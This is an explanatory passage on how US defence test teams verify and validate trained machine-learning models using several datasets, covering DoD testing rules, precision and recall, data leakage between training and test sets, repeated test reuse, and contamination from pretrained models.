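# Verifying and validating trained machine-learning models with several datasets in defence acquisition

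## What is tested, on which data, and by whom

Verification and validation with several datasets is a method for judging whether a trained machine-learning model will work well enough for a buyer's intended use. Armed forces buy such models as parts of larger systems, for instance to recognise vehicles from a drone, search satellite images or detect chemical agents in air samples. A model cannot be tested in every situation in which it will be used, so test teams run it on datasets, which are collections of examples with known answers, and infer from the scores how well it will perform. Each dataset comes from particular places, sensors and seasons, so its score is only a limited guide to performance in other conditions. Test teams therefore use several datasets that differ in origin, in who holds them and in the conditions they cover.

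In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of military systems that contain artificial intelligence. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and falls under the department's general instruction on testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement for that instruction up to April 2026. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on earlier tests, while the contractor is still building the system.

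### A program fitted to examples

A conventional program consists of rules written by a programmer, which a reviewer can read and compare with the requirements. For a trained model, the developers instead choose a general formula with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called parameters. A learning algorithm runs examples through the formula, compares the outputs with the correct answers, and adjusts the parameters to improve a numerical measure of success. It repeats this until the measure stops improving. The developers then fix the parameters, and the resulting model is tested.

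In an invented example, the source code of a detector of aircraft in satellite images would show how the computer multiplies pixel values by parameters and adds up the results. The code could be identical for a detector of ships, because everything specific to aircraft is in the parameter values. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning in terms of the problem, as the Department of Defense notes in its guidebook. A reviewer who reads the code therefore learns next to nothing about whether the detector will find a transport plane on a snowy airfield.

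A tester who tries inputs instead of reading the model still faces obstacles. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) point to the size of the input space, which no test can cover, and the lack of a "test oracle", a reliable source of the right answer for each input. For the aircraft detector, somebody has to look at every image and decide whether the grey smudge by the hangar is an aeroplane. A labelled dataset is a collection of these decisions and is expensive to make, which is largely why it matters so much who owns each dataset and who sees it.

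Training also involves chance, so the same data can yield different models in different runs. In its manual, the Department of Defense tells test planners to take this into account. A test result therefore applies only to the fixed set of parameters that was tested. If the contractor trains again, even on the same images, the result does not describe the new model.

Testers of physical equipment can usually estimate performance between their measurements. An aircraft's performance changes smoothly over most of its range, and testers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, small changes in a trained model's input can produce large changes in its output, and there is usually no comparable theory for predicting where.

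Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a failure described by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in 2021. An experimental target recogniser first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson estimated that the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it reported 90% confidence in its answers. He blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed together, so the account does not show which changes caused the failure. Separate datasets, each with one change, could have narrowed down the cause.

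### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a model meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it is fit for its intended use. Suppose the contract for the aircraft detector requires it to find 90% of the aircraft in an agreed set of images. Verification means running the detector on those images and counting the aircraft it finds. Validation means finding out whether image analysts can do their work with it in the regions and seasons they cover, given the number of false alarms it produces.

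A model can pass verification but fail validation. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector whose contractor is rewarded for a high probability of detection. Training therefore penalises missed attacks heavily, false alarms multiply, and the detector may be useless on a mission. It could still meet every number in its specification, so checking it against the specification would not reveal that the specification itself is at fault.

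The Department of Defense's official definitions of verification and validation fit trained models rather awkwardly because the department wrote them for simulations. In the glossary of Instruction 5000.98, verification compares a simulation with its developer's description and specifications, and validation compares it with the real world, from the perspective of its intended uses. A flight simulator can represent an aircraft well or badly, but an aircraft detector does not represent anything in quite that way. The department's guidebook adapts both terms to trained models. Model verification means establishing that learning has succeeded, with reasonable performance on data outside the training set. Model validation means establishing that the performance is adequate for the operational environment and for the way the force plans to use the system. When the guidebook came out in February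 2025, there were no published procedures or standards for verifying or validating a machine-learning model.

Verification and validation also apply to the datasets. Verifying a dataset includes checking that the labels are correct, that there are enough examples and that nobody has tampered with the data. Validating it means checking that it covers the mission. A set of ten thousand correctly labelled desert images could pass verification, but it would fail validation if the detector were meant for use in northern Norway.

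The term "validation dataset" is misleading here because buyers of equipment use "validation" to mean checking fitness for use. In machine learning, developers typically train many candidate models with different settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network, score each on the validation dataset and keep the best. This tuning is part of building the model. If a contractor reports 95% on the validation dataset, that score shows how the tuning went but does not establish that the model is fit for use.

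### Accuracy, precision and recall

The manual requires a programme's test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. All three are calculated by sorting right and wrong answers into four groups and counting them. Suppose analysts cut satellite images into 1,000 tiles, of which 50 show an aircraft. A detector marks 60 tiles, of which 40 show an aircraft (true positives) and 20 do not (false positives, or false alarms). It misses the other 10 aircraft tiles (false negatives) and correctly leaves 930 empty tiles unmarked (true negatives).

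- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct: (40 + 930) / 1,000 = 97%.
- **Precision** is the share of marked tiles that really show an aircraft: 40 / (40 + 20) = 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of aircraft tiles that the detector marked: 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%.

The 97% accuracy is little evidence that the detector works well, because a detector that never marked anything would reach 95% on the same tiles, with a recall of zero. The Department of Defense's guidebook illustrates this problem with an imaginary terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is almost perfectly accurate.

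Precision also depends on how common aircraft are in the dataset, which matters when comparing datasets. If the detector keeps the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on empty tiles, but searches a region where only 10 tiles in 1,000 show an aircraft, it will find 8 of them and raise about 21 false alarms. Its precision falls from 67% to about 28%. A developer who fills a test dataset with busy airfields will measure a higher precision than analysts will get when searching mostly empty countryside.

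Developers can usually trade precision against recall by changing the threshold at which the detector marks a tile. The right threshold depends on the mission. An analyst who checks every marked tile by eye may accept many false alarms to avoid missing an aircraft, but a commander who acts directly on the marks may not. Some developers report only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight. The guidebook's caution about this score seems right, since few commanders would consider two models equally good just because their F1 scores match.

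None of these measures alone shows how performance varies with conditions. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. A buyer who knew only the 60% figure would not know about this drop, and testing only on images with clear skies would presumably have produced a higher figure.

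### The people involved

The programme manager is the government official who runs the purchase and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. The contractor builds the model and usually assembles its training data. Developmental testers examine the system while it is being developed to find faults and measure progress, and their findings go back to the contractor.

Each US military department has an operational test agency outside the programme. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, the agency reports directly to the chief of the service. Its job under the instruction is to test the system, or a representative version of it, under realistic combat conditions with typical military users, and to evaluate whether it works in its missions. The reporting line is separate partly because an official who has spent years and a budget on a programme has reasons to want it to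 succeed.

These parties meet in an integrated test team, which the programme manager charters at the start. The team includes representatives of the testers and users, and experts in statistics and AI. For systems that contain AI, the programme manager must also appoint a "trusted agent", who works with the test organisations to identify and maintain the test datasets.

The agency tests more than the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide testing into three stages: the model alone, the model integrated into the system, and the system in service. Most published research concerns the first stage, and running a model on a dataset belongs mainly to that stage. The manual emphasizes the integrated system in operational testing, so dataset scores are one part of the evidence the agency needs.

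### Four datasets and what a good score on each is worth

Paragraph 3.2.b of the manual requires every programme to have a data management plan covering training, validation, test and independent test datasets. The Department of Defense distinguishes these datasets by their purpose, their origin and who may see them.

**Training datasets** hold the examples to which the contractor fits the model. They may contain real data, synthetic data (made by a simulator or a generative model) or both. The manual bars their use for evaluating operational performance. This is sensible because a model with millions of parameters can overfit, which means it reproduces the right answers for its training images, including their noise and chance details, without learning anything that applies to new ones. A high training score therefore shows little more than that the fitting procedure worked, but a model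 that fails on its own training examples is unlikely to do better on others. The contractor normally holds these data, but the programme manager must give the test organisations access to them and their metadata so that testers can find out which conditions the training covered.

**Validation datasets** come from the same population as the training data, often from the same collection of images. The developers use them throughout development for tuning. A common procedure is k-fold cross-validation, in which the developers split the data into k parts, train on all but one, score on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. A good score shows that the model can handle new examples similar to those it was trained on. The score tends to overstate the model's performance, because the developers picked the model for that score, and the top scorer among many similar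 candidates is partly lucky. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers usually train the chosen design one last time on the training and validation data together. The delivered model has therefore been fitted to the validation examples too, and the validation score was measured on earlier versions of it.

Developers and testers use the **test dataset** after training ends. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data at the start for this dataset and for independent testing. Under the manual, the test dataset may come from the same population as the training data, and developers and testers share it so that they evaluate the model consistently. If the contractor measures a recall of 88% and the government measures 81%, for example, both can examine the same images to find out why. A good score is evidence that the finished model works on new examples from the population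 the dataset came from, but not that it works in conditions absent from that population, such as snow. Because the contractor has the images, the government must also trust that nobody tuned the model to them.

The contractor never receives the **independent test dataset**, which must not share any examples with the other datasets. It must be representative of operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those of defence planners, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Like the training data, it may mix real and synthetic examples. The Department of Defense also requires it to take account of the kinds of examples in the training and validation data (in-distribution samples) and to add new kinds (out-of-distribution samples). It should grow over time. The testers use it to judge the finished model for the government. A good score on it is the strongest evidence of the four, because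 the dataset comes closest to the intended use and the contractor could not prepare for it. However, the score only reflects performance on the kinds of examples the dataset contains, and a good overall score may come mostly from familiar examples and hide failures on unfamiliar ones.

The guidebook's description of the independent test dataset is weaker than the manual's. In its glossary, the Department of Defense defines the dataset as a subset set aside from the common pool of data, possibly with synthetic additions, and elsewhere the guidebook advises checking that the parts of the pool are statistically similar. If the pool has no examples with snow, a random subset of it won't have any either. Even if kept secret, such a subset may add little to what the shared test dataset has already shown, apart from protection against tuning. The guidebook does acknowledge the problem. It warns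 that test data too similar to the training data can make an evaluation inapplicable to new conditions, and that test data too dissimilar can make the model fail without revealing much. The manual's version, which includes both familiar and new kinds of examples in one dataset, is more useful to a buyer.

The manual uses the term "test datasets" inconsistently. Under paragraph 3.2.b, developers and testers share the test datasets, but paragraph 3.8.b requires the test organisations to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The two paragraphs are compatible only if 3.8.b refers to the independent test datasets.

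### What the manual asks for and what it leaves open

The instruction to use several datasets together is a single line in paragraph 3.7.b, which lists the integrated test team's duties. Under the fifth item, the team must help determine how to verify and validate the trained model's performance "using a combination of datasets". The Department of Defense does not say in the manual which datasets to combine, though the four in paragraph 3.2.b are the obvious candidates. It also does not say how much weight to give each, what to do when the scores conflict, or what result is good enough.

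Elsewhere, the manual requires test plans to describe how the training and validation datasets relate to the test datasets, for example in their provenance and their coverage of the expected operating conditions, and to state which data are real and which are synthetic. It also mentions possible criteria for an adequate test, namely measures of how much the test dataset differs from the training dataset and of which combinations of features a dataset contains compared with the operational environment. It gives no formulas or thresholds for these measures, so a test team that wants a procedure has to put one together from the technical literature.

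The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model is fitted to examples with known answers, because the department considers test procedures most mature there. The aircraft detector is a typical case. The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The department intends to extend the manual to these when test procedures for them mature. The exclusion is understandable because the four-dataset scheme requires each example to have a right answer to score against, and a long piece of generated text may have many acceptable versions or none.

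The manual may cover only part of a fielded system. According to Air Force Times, Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's generative language model, which ranked targets by strategic importance. The manual covers an object recogniser in such a system, but not the language model that works on its results.

### The data for the aircraft detector

Three factors affect how well the invented detector works. Terrain has three levels (desert, temperate and snow), time of day has two (morning and afternoon), and viewing angle has two (steep, with the satellite almost overhead, and shallow, with the satellite viewing the ground from the side). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

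The contractor's training data contain every desert and every temperate combination, eight in all, and no snow. The government's independent test data contain all four temperate combinations and two with snow, both at a steep angle, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Since morning and afternoon always occur together in these data, six rows are enough to show everything:

| Terrain | Viewing angle | Training data | Independent test data |
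|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Steep | Yes | No |
| Desert | Shallow | Yes | No |
| Temperate | Steep | Yes | Yes |
| Temperate | Shallow | Yes | Yes |
| Snow | Steep | No | Yes |
| Snow | Shallow | No | No |

If the contractor splits its collection at random to get a validation and a test dataset, those will lack snow too, and a detector could score excellently on both yet fail on every snow-covered airfield. Testing on the independent data can expose such a failure, at least at a steep angle. The independent images of temperate terrain are new but show familiar conditions, so a poor result on them would be harder to excuse. The government has no desert images of its own and depends on what the contractor shares. Neither side has images of snow at a shallow angle.

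## Keeping the test data separate from the training data

A test score predicts performance on new images only if the model and its developers have learned nothing from the test images beforehand. Early exposure to test information is called leakage. A detector trained on a test image, or on another frame from the same drone pass, can give the right answer from memory, and its score then overstates how well it will do on later flights.

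### Leakage in published research

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from science, not from defence programmes. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had checked their own fields' machine-learning papers for errors. Every review found leakage, in 294 papers altogether. By May 2024, the running list that the two researchers keep on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In satellite imaging, all 17 papers reviewed had training and test examples that were not independent of each other.

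These totals do not show how common errors are, because Kapoor and Narayanan included only fields where a review had reported errors. They call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

These scientists usually had the whole dataset while they built the model, and a contractor that reports a score on its own test dataset is in much the same position. In modelling competitions, an impartial organiser keeps the test examples from the competitors until the end. The manual's independent test dataset follows the same idea.

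### Duplicate images

The simplest kind of leakage occurs when the same image is in both the training and the test dataset. This happens easily when developers merge collections that share a source, or when somebody copies files under new names. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, checked one release of HERIDAL, a set of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. Of its 103 test images, 66 were byte-for-byte identical to training images. Some location codes that appeared only in the test data were second names for training locations.

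Testers can find identical files by comparing their hashes, which are short numbers calculated from each file's contents. Comparing file names is less reliable. *ReuScope* (2026) audited a public collection of medical video and found 216 groups of identical files that appeared in both the training and validation data. A search by name would have missed 45 of them.

An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody crops, resizes or recompresses the image, so finding near-duplicates requires another method, such as perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash summarises the visible pattern of an image, so similar images get similar hashes. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, grouped images whose 64-bit perceptual hashes differed from a central image's in at most 6 bits, and kept each group on one side of the split. A random split would have left 75% of the test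 images with a near-duplicate in the training data.

Another method uses a trained neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used this method in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* to search seven widely used datasets. Every dataset had some images in both its training and test data, with an overlap of up to 10%. The researchers set a strict similarity threshold to avoid false matches. As a result, the search caught only 16% of the copies they had deliberately cropped, rotated or recoloured. If such a search finds no duplicates, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

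The number of duplicates found also depends on what the searcher counts as a duplicate. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, have duplicates in the training data, where another team had counted 8%.

Duplicates can also pass from one dataset to the next. The audit in *MMATR-X* (2026) traced overlapping images in two radar collections to SAR-AIRcraft-1.0, whose original release had duplicates across its training and test data. A ministry that bought an aircraft detector and tested it on a collection derived from that release could inherit the duplicates without knowing it.

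The remedy is to search for duplicates before splitting the data and to keep each group of near-duplicates in the same subset. The government also has to check its independent test dataset for matches with all the data the contractor used.

### Images from one flight or site

Removing duplicate files does not make the datasets independent. A drone camera may record thirty frames a second, and successive frames show the same vehicles, shadows and mud even though no two files are identical. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes how a random split of VisDrone, a popular collection of drone video, can put neighbouring frames into both the training and the validation data. In one part of the collection that the *ReuScope* audit covered, no identical file appeared in both sets, but all 41 videos had frames in both. The typical validation frame came directly before or after a training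 frame.

A model tested on such data can succeed by recognising the recording. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, analysed how this happens in systems that identify drones from their radio signals. Researchers usually cut a few long recordings into many short segments. All the segments from one recording have the same label and the same distinctive background of echoes and Wi-Fi traffic. If the researchers split the segments at random, those from one recording can end up in both the training and test data, and a model can then label the test segments correctly from the background alone.

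Shulman worked this out for a simple mathematical case with two drone types and *R* recordings of each. Every segment has *d* features. One feature differs slightly between the two types, enough for an accuracy of at most about 65% on a new recording. The other *d* − 1 features contain only the fingerprint. A theorem by Thomas Cover gives the chance that a flat boundary can sort 2*R* randomly placed points by their labels, whatever the labels are. The chance is 100% when 2*R* is at most *d* − 1, and it falls to 50% when 2*R* is 2(*d* − 1). With few recordings and many features, even a very simple model can memorise every recording.

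Shulman also ran a simulation with 20 features and eight recordings of each type. The table gives the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The first column is the strength of the fingerprint relative to the noise in each segment.

| Fingerprint strength | Accuracy, segments split at random | Accuracy, whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
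| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

In the last row, the model gets a perfect score with the random split but does no better than a coin toss on new recordings.

The real data in Shulman's study support the same conclusion but are very limited. The public DroneRF dataset has four recordings of each of two drone types. The F1 score for telling them apart, averaged over the types, fell from 0.74 with a random split to 0.46 with whole recordings held out. A second analysis in the paper gives 0.52. Both 0.46 and 0.52 are close to chance, which supports the warning, but eight recordings are too few to establish the true value. The paper's confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.47 looks too narrow because it treats the segments as independent, contrary to the paper's main argument.

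Venkat and Anjali found a similar drop in thermal images from drones. They used the frame numbers of a public dataset to infer 39 blocks of recording, all of which had frames in both the published training and test data. On the published split, a small detector found 32.7% of the people at a target of one false alarm per ten frames. With whole blocks held out, it found 12.3%. Venkat and Anjali call the comparison exploratory. They had no flight logs to confirm the blocks, and the detector exceeded its false-alarm target by more on the held-out blocks than on the published split.

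Training and test data can also overlap when they come from the same satellite image, because neighbouring pieces of the image can cover some of the same ground. *Validating Hyperspectral Image Segmentation* (2018) describes this problem for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelength. Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, measured it on one such image. The models had to name the material at each pixel from the 9 × 9 patch around it. When Alkhatib chose training and test pixels at random, 45% of the area of the test patches also lay in training patches of the same material. Choosing them further apart cut the overlap to under 2%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 96.17% to 55.20%.

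Shared pixels probably do not explain all of that drop. Training pixels from a smaller area presumably show less of the variety within each material, which makes the second test harder for a reason unrelated to the overlap. Alkhatib attributes the high score only partly to the overlap.

Leakage can also distort a comparison between bidders. In TreeSatAI, a set of aerial images for recognising tree species, 28.8% of the official test patches overlap a training or validation patch, according to *Does It Depend on the Split?* (2026). Both models in that study did better near the training patches, but one gained more than the other. If a ministry used such a test to choose between two contractors, it might pick the model that had adapted more closely to the training sites.

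The usual remedy is to assign whole recordings, flights or sites to one side of the split. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones filmed from other aircraft, puts 68 groups of recordings into training, 15 into validation and 26 into testing, with all 15 kinds of drone in each set. Separate recordings can still cover the same ground. *BhopalMLS* (2026) splits its laser scans of city streets by survey route and reports that 35.0% of the test route lies within 5 metres of a training route. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) finds that 89.6% of test samples in the driving dataset NAVSIM overlap training samples within a radius of 4 metres, and proposes assigning whole regions of each city to one side of the split.

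How separate the test data must be from the training data depends on the intended use. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between training and test examples as leakage if the claim is about cases with the same dependence. If analysts will use the aircraft detector to watch the ten airfields in its training data, later images of those airfields are a fair test. If they will search for airfields that nobody has photographed before, the testers should hold out whole airfields. In both cases the test images should be newer than the training images, because the detector will always be used on images taken after its training.

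Splitting by flight or site leaves fewer independent trials in the test set than the number of frames suggests. Thirty thousand frames from six flights are much closer to six independent trials than to thirty thousand. In Shulman's simulation, the uncertainty in held-out accuracy was about ±13 percentage points with two recordings of each type and ±3 points with 32.

### Preparing all the data together

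Developers rarely train on raw data. They rescale brightness, fill in missing values, discard features that seem useless and make extra copies of rare examples. If they do any of this before splitting the collection, the training data contain traces of the test data. Suppose the contractor for the aircraft detector has only 20 images of a rare bomber, copies each ten times to balance the collection, and then splits it at random. Nearly every bomber image will appear in both the training data and the test data.

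Filling in missing values is a less obvious way to mix test data with training data. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four studies that predicted the outbreak of civil war. All four had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One study had estimated missing values from the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in, and the fourth had used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models no longer had a substantial advantage. Reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors, so testers have good reason to ask for a contractor's code as well as its report.

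Developers can leak information about the test data in the same way when they choose settings by hand. In an early run, Venkat and Anjali chose the settings for their detector's first stage using 200 frames, all from blocks they later held out. When they chose the settings again without those blocks, the share of people the detector found fell from 12.3% to 10.4%. The uncertainty is large enough that chance could explain the difference, but they were right to drop the 12.3% figure as their main result.

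To avoid this, developers should split the data first, calculate every average, scale and filter from the training data alone, and apply them unchanged to the test data. An independent test dataset enforces this order as long as the contractor delivers the preparation code with the model. The separation is lost if the contractor instead asks for the government's images to "calibrate" the detector.

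### Repeated tests on the same data

A test dataset can also become unreliable even if no test image enters the training data. When a contractor repeatedly submits a model, receives a score and revises the model, it keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes help only by chance, on these particular images. After many rounds, the model scores higher on the test dataset than it would on new images.

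Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that using the test set to choose a model's attributes can inflate its test accuracy. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every example at random with one of two labels, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and 10,000 in a test set. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the test set but 50% on fresh data.

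Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its scores on the training and test data. If the scores are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the analyst receives a corrected score with random noise added, and the program deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, the program stops answering. Because most answers reveal little about the test data, the analyst can ask many questions before the test set becomes unreliable. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The team used weaker settings there than their proof requires, so the experiment illustrates the method more than it confirms the guarantee.

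A test agency can get some of this protection by telling the contractor only "pass" or "fail". After *k* such answers, there are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of replies. Dwork and colleagues show that the chance of a misleading result for the next model is then at most 2^*k* times the chance for a model built without any feedback.

Suppose the government measures recall on *n* independent images of aircraft. For a model fixed in advance, the chance that the measured recall is wrong by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e^(−2*n* × 0.05²). With 4,000 aircraft, that limit is about 4 in a billion, and ten pass-or-fail answers raise it to about 4 in a million. With 1,000 aircraft, the limit is 1.3% before any answers and above 100% after ten, so it no longer guarantees anything. These limits describe the worst case, and a contractor acting in good faith will raise the chance of error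 far less. But the calculation also assumes that the images are independent, so the limits don't apply to images from a handful of flights.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of photographs that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could not explain these drops, since the random error for 10,000 images is about one point.

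Years of tuning to the old test images do not explain the lower scores on the new images well. Tuning should have hurt the newer models most, because their developers had more old results to tune to. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the old test set went with about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old ImageNet set.

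A buyer cannot conclude from a lower score on fresh data that the contractor tuned its model to the old data, because small choices in collecting and selecting images can by themselves lower the score by ten points. But two large public collections are too little evidence to conclude that reusing test data is harmless for a small military dataset on which a contract payment depends.

The practical approach is to use the shared test dataset for everyday work and the independent one rarely, recording each use of the latter. Testers will still need new data eventually, and according to the manual, testing a model may include adding to the independent dataset. If testers show the contractor the images on which its model failed, they should move those images to the shared dataset and replace them in the independent one.

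### The trusted agent and the withheld data

The manual relies on the test agency and the programme's trusted agent to protect the independent test dataset, mainly by controlling who holds it.

The Department of Defense does not define "trusted agent" in the manual's glossary. It does not specify who may do the job, or whether the agent may work for the programme office. That matters because the programme manager, who has an interest in a good result, sets up the role together with the test organisations. Another ministry copying this arrangement would do well to decide who employs the agent and who can dismiss them.

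The rule on overlap is also too narrow. Under the manual, the independent test dataset must have "no common instance" with the other datasets. Two successive frames of one flight are different instances, so a dataset could comply and still have the fault that auditors found in the medical videos. Test plans must describe differences in the provenance of the data, which gives testers grounds to insist on separate flights and sites, but the manual does not require them.

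Checking for overlap creates a difficulty because somebody has to hold both the contractor's data and the government's. Under the manual, the testers hold both. They also need the training data to tell which kinds of examples in their own dataset are new to the model.

The check can also leak information about the test data. If testers run the comparison on the contractor's computers, they put their images on those computers. If they tell the contractor which of its images matched, the contractor learns something about what the test contains. It is safer for the testers to use their own machines and remove the matching images from their own dataset without telling the contractor. However, they may lose valuable images, perhaps of the sites that matter most.

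A contractor that is unwilling to hand over its images could supply only their hashes. This would protect its collection but make the check much weaker. *SAREO-FM* (2026) explains that, in satellite data, resized crops from the same scene can have different file hashes. A complete check also needs the source, the coordinates, and identifiers for the original scene and the event it shows.

### Rights to the contractor's data

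Testers can compare datasets only if the contract entitles the government to them. If the contract mentions only "data", it may be unclear whether that includes the training, validation and test data. A ministry might believe it has bought these datasets but receive manuals and test reports instead.

The manual makes the programme manager responsible for preventing this. The duty covers the datasets and their metadata, the trained models, and the associated data rights. The test organisations are to help with the contract. The manual suggests they seek access to the contractor's computing environment, training and validation datasets, models with their parameters, and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the performance results the contractor reports.

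The contract has to include all this before the ministry signs it. Suppose the maker of the aircraft detector licensed half of its training images from a commercial satellite company, under terms that forbid sharing them. If the ministry discovers this a month before operational testing, it can either pay whatever the company asks or test without checking for overlap. If it had asked before signing, it could have required images with suitable licences or chosen another bidder.

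The contract should also specify the metadata, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) reports that one of four radar test datasets came without coordinates, so it could not be checked for geographic overlap with the training data. According to *MMATR-X*, many public test datasets for satellite images lack coordinates, times or scene identifiers for each image.

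### General-purpose models

A contract with the contractor does not help when the contractor never had some of the training data. Many developers now start from a general-purpose model that another company trained on an enormous collection of data, often from the web (pretraining), and then train it further on their own examples. If the pretraining data included test examples, the test is contaminated, and the contractor and the ministry may both be unable to find out. The manual excludes generative AI, but contamination can also affect an ordinary aircraft detector built on a pretrained image model.

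Where researchers can inspect pretraining data, they tend to find test images in it. Ramos and colleagues examined pretraining collections such as LAION, which has about 400 million images from the web, and found leaked images from every test collection they checked. They also report that the developers of CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text, found overlaps of up to 21.5% between its training data and the datasets they used to test it. The exceptions were artificial images and datasets newer than CLIP's training data.

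Military test data can also appear in pretraining data. MSTAR, a standard public set of radar images of military vehicles, is part of a pretraining collection called SAR-1M. *SAREO-FM* uses that collection, so it does not count its result on MSTAR as a test on unseen data. It relies mainly on a dataset that is not in SAR-1M.

Contamination does not always raise scores noticeably. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* reports that removing every pretraining image identified as close to a test location, then retraining the model from the start, changed results on all four tasks by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is possibly because this kind of pretraining uses images without the answers to the later test. Ramos and colleagues distinguish such image-only leakage from full leakage, in which the training data also includes the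 answers. Full leakage is more serious, and may well occur in language models trained on web pages, where a test question and its answer can appear on the same page.

A buyer without access to the pretraining data has to look for indirect signs that a model was trained on the test questions. One method is to give a language model the first half of a published test question. If the model completes it word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, the question may still have been there, because training on a text can improve a model's answers even when the model can't reproduce the text.

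Another method is to build a new test set like the old one and compare several models on both, as Recht and colleagues did. If every model scores lower on the new set, the new examples may just be harder. A model whose score drops much further than others with similar old scores is more suspicious.

Private and newly collected test data avoid much of this problem. A model cannot have memorised images that a ministry took itself and never released, or images taken after the model's training ended. But the developer may already have other unpublished images, because a satellite company may have sold them to both the developer and the ministry. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the first test also sends the images to the developer. The ministry then needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them or a copy of the model on its own computers. Images taken this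 spring are new to a model trained last year, but the version that replaces it may have been trained on them.

Testers cannot find out what a model was trained on by testing it with private data. New images may show a well-known airfield that appears thousands of times on the web, and a private dataset can have the flaws of the single collection it came from. For the aircraft detector, the training-data column in the table of conditions would have question marks instead of "yes" and "no". A good score on temperate airfields would still be evidence of how the detector performs on them, but the testers could not tell whether a good score on snow meant that the detector coped with unfamiliar conditions or that its training data had included snow.

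## Describing the conditions in which the model must work

The table for the aircraft detector had three factors: terrain, time of day and viewing angle. In a real programme, the test team has to work out the factors from the mission and then record the value of each one for every image. Testers can only use the listed factors to break down a score or look for gaps in a dataset.

### From a mission to a list of factors

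Suppose the ministry says that analysts will use the detector to search commercial satellite images for military aircraft at airfields in northern Europe and North Africa, in daylight, all year round. The test team goes through this mission description phrase by phrase and asks what could change how an aircraft or its surroundings look.

| Phrase in the mission | Factor | Levels | Source of the value |
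|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe and North Africa, all year round | Terrain | Desert, temperate, snow | A person looks at the image |
| In daylight | Time of day | Morning, afternoon | Time stamp, converted to local time |
| Commercial satellite images | Viewing angle | Steep, shallow | Satellite company's records |
| Commercial satellite images | Resolution | Fine, coarse | Satellite company's records |
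| Military aircraft | Aircraft type | Fighter, transport, bomber | The label |

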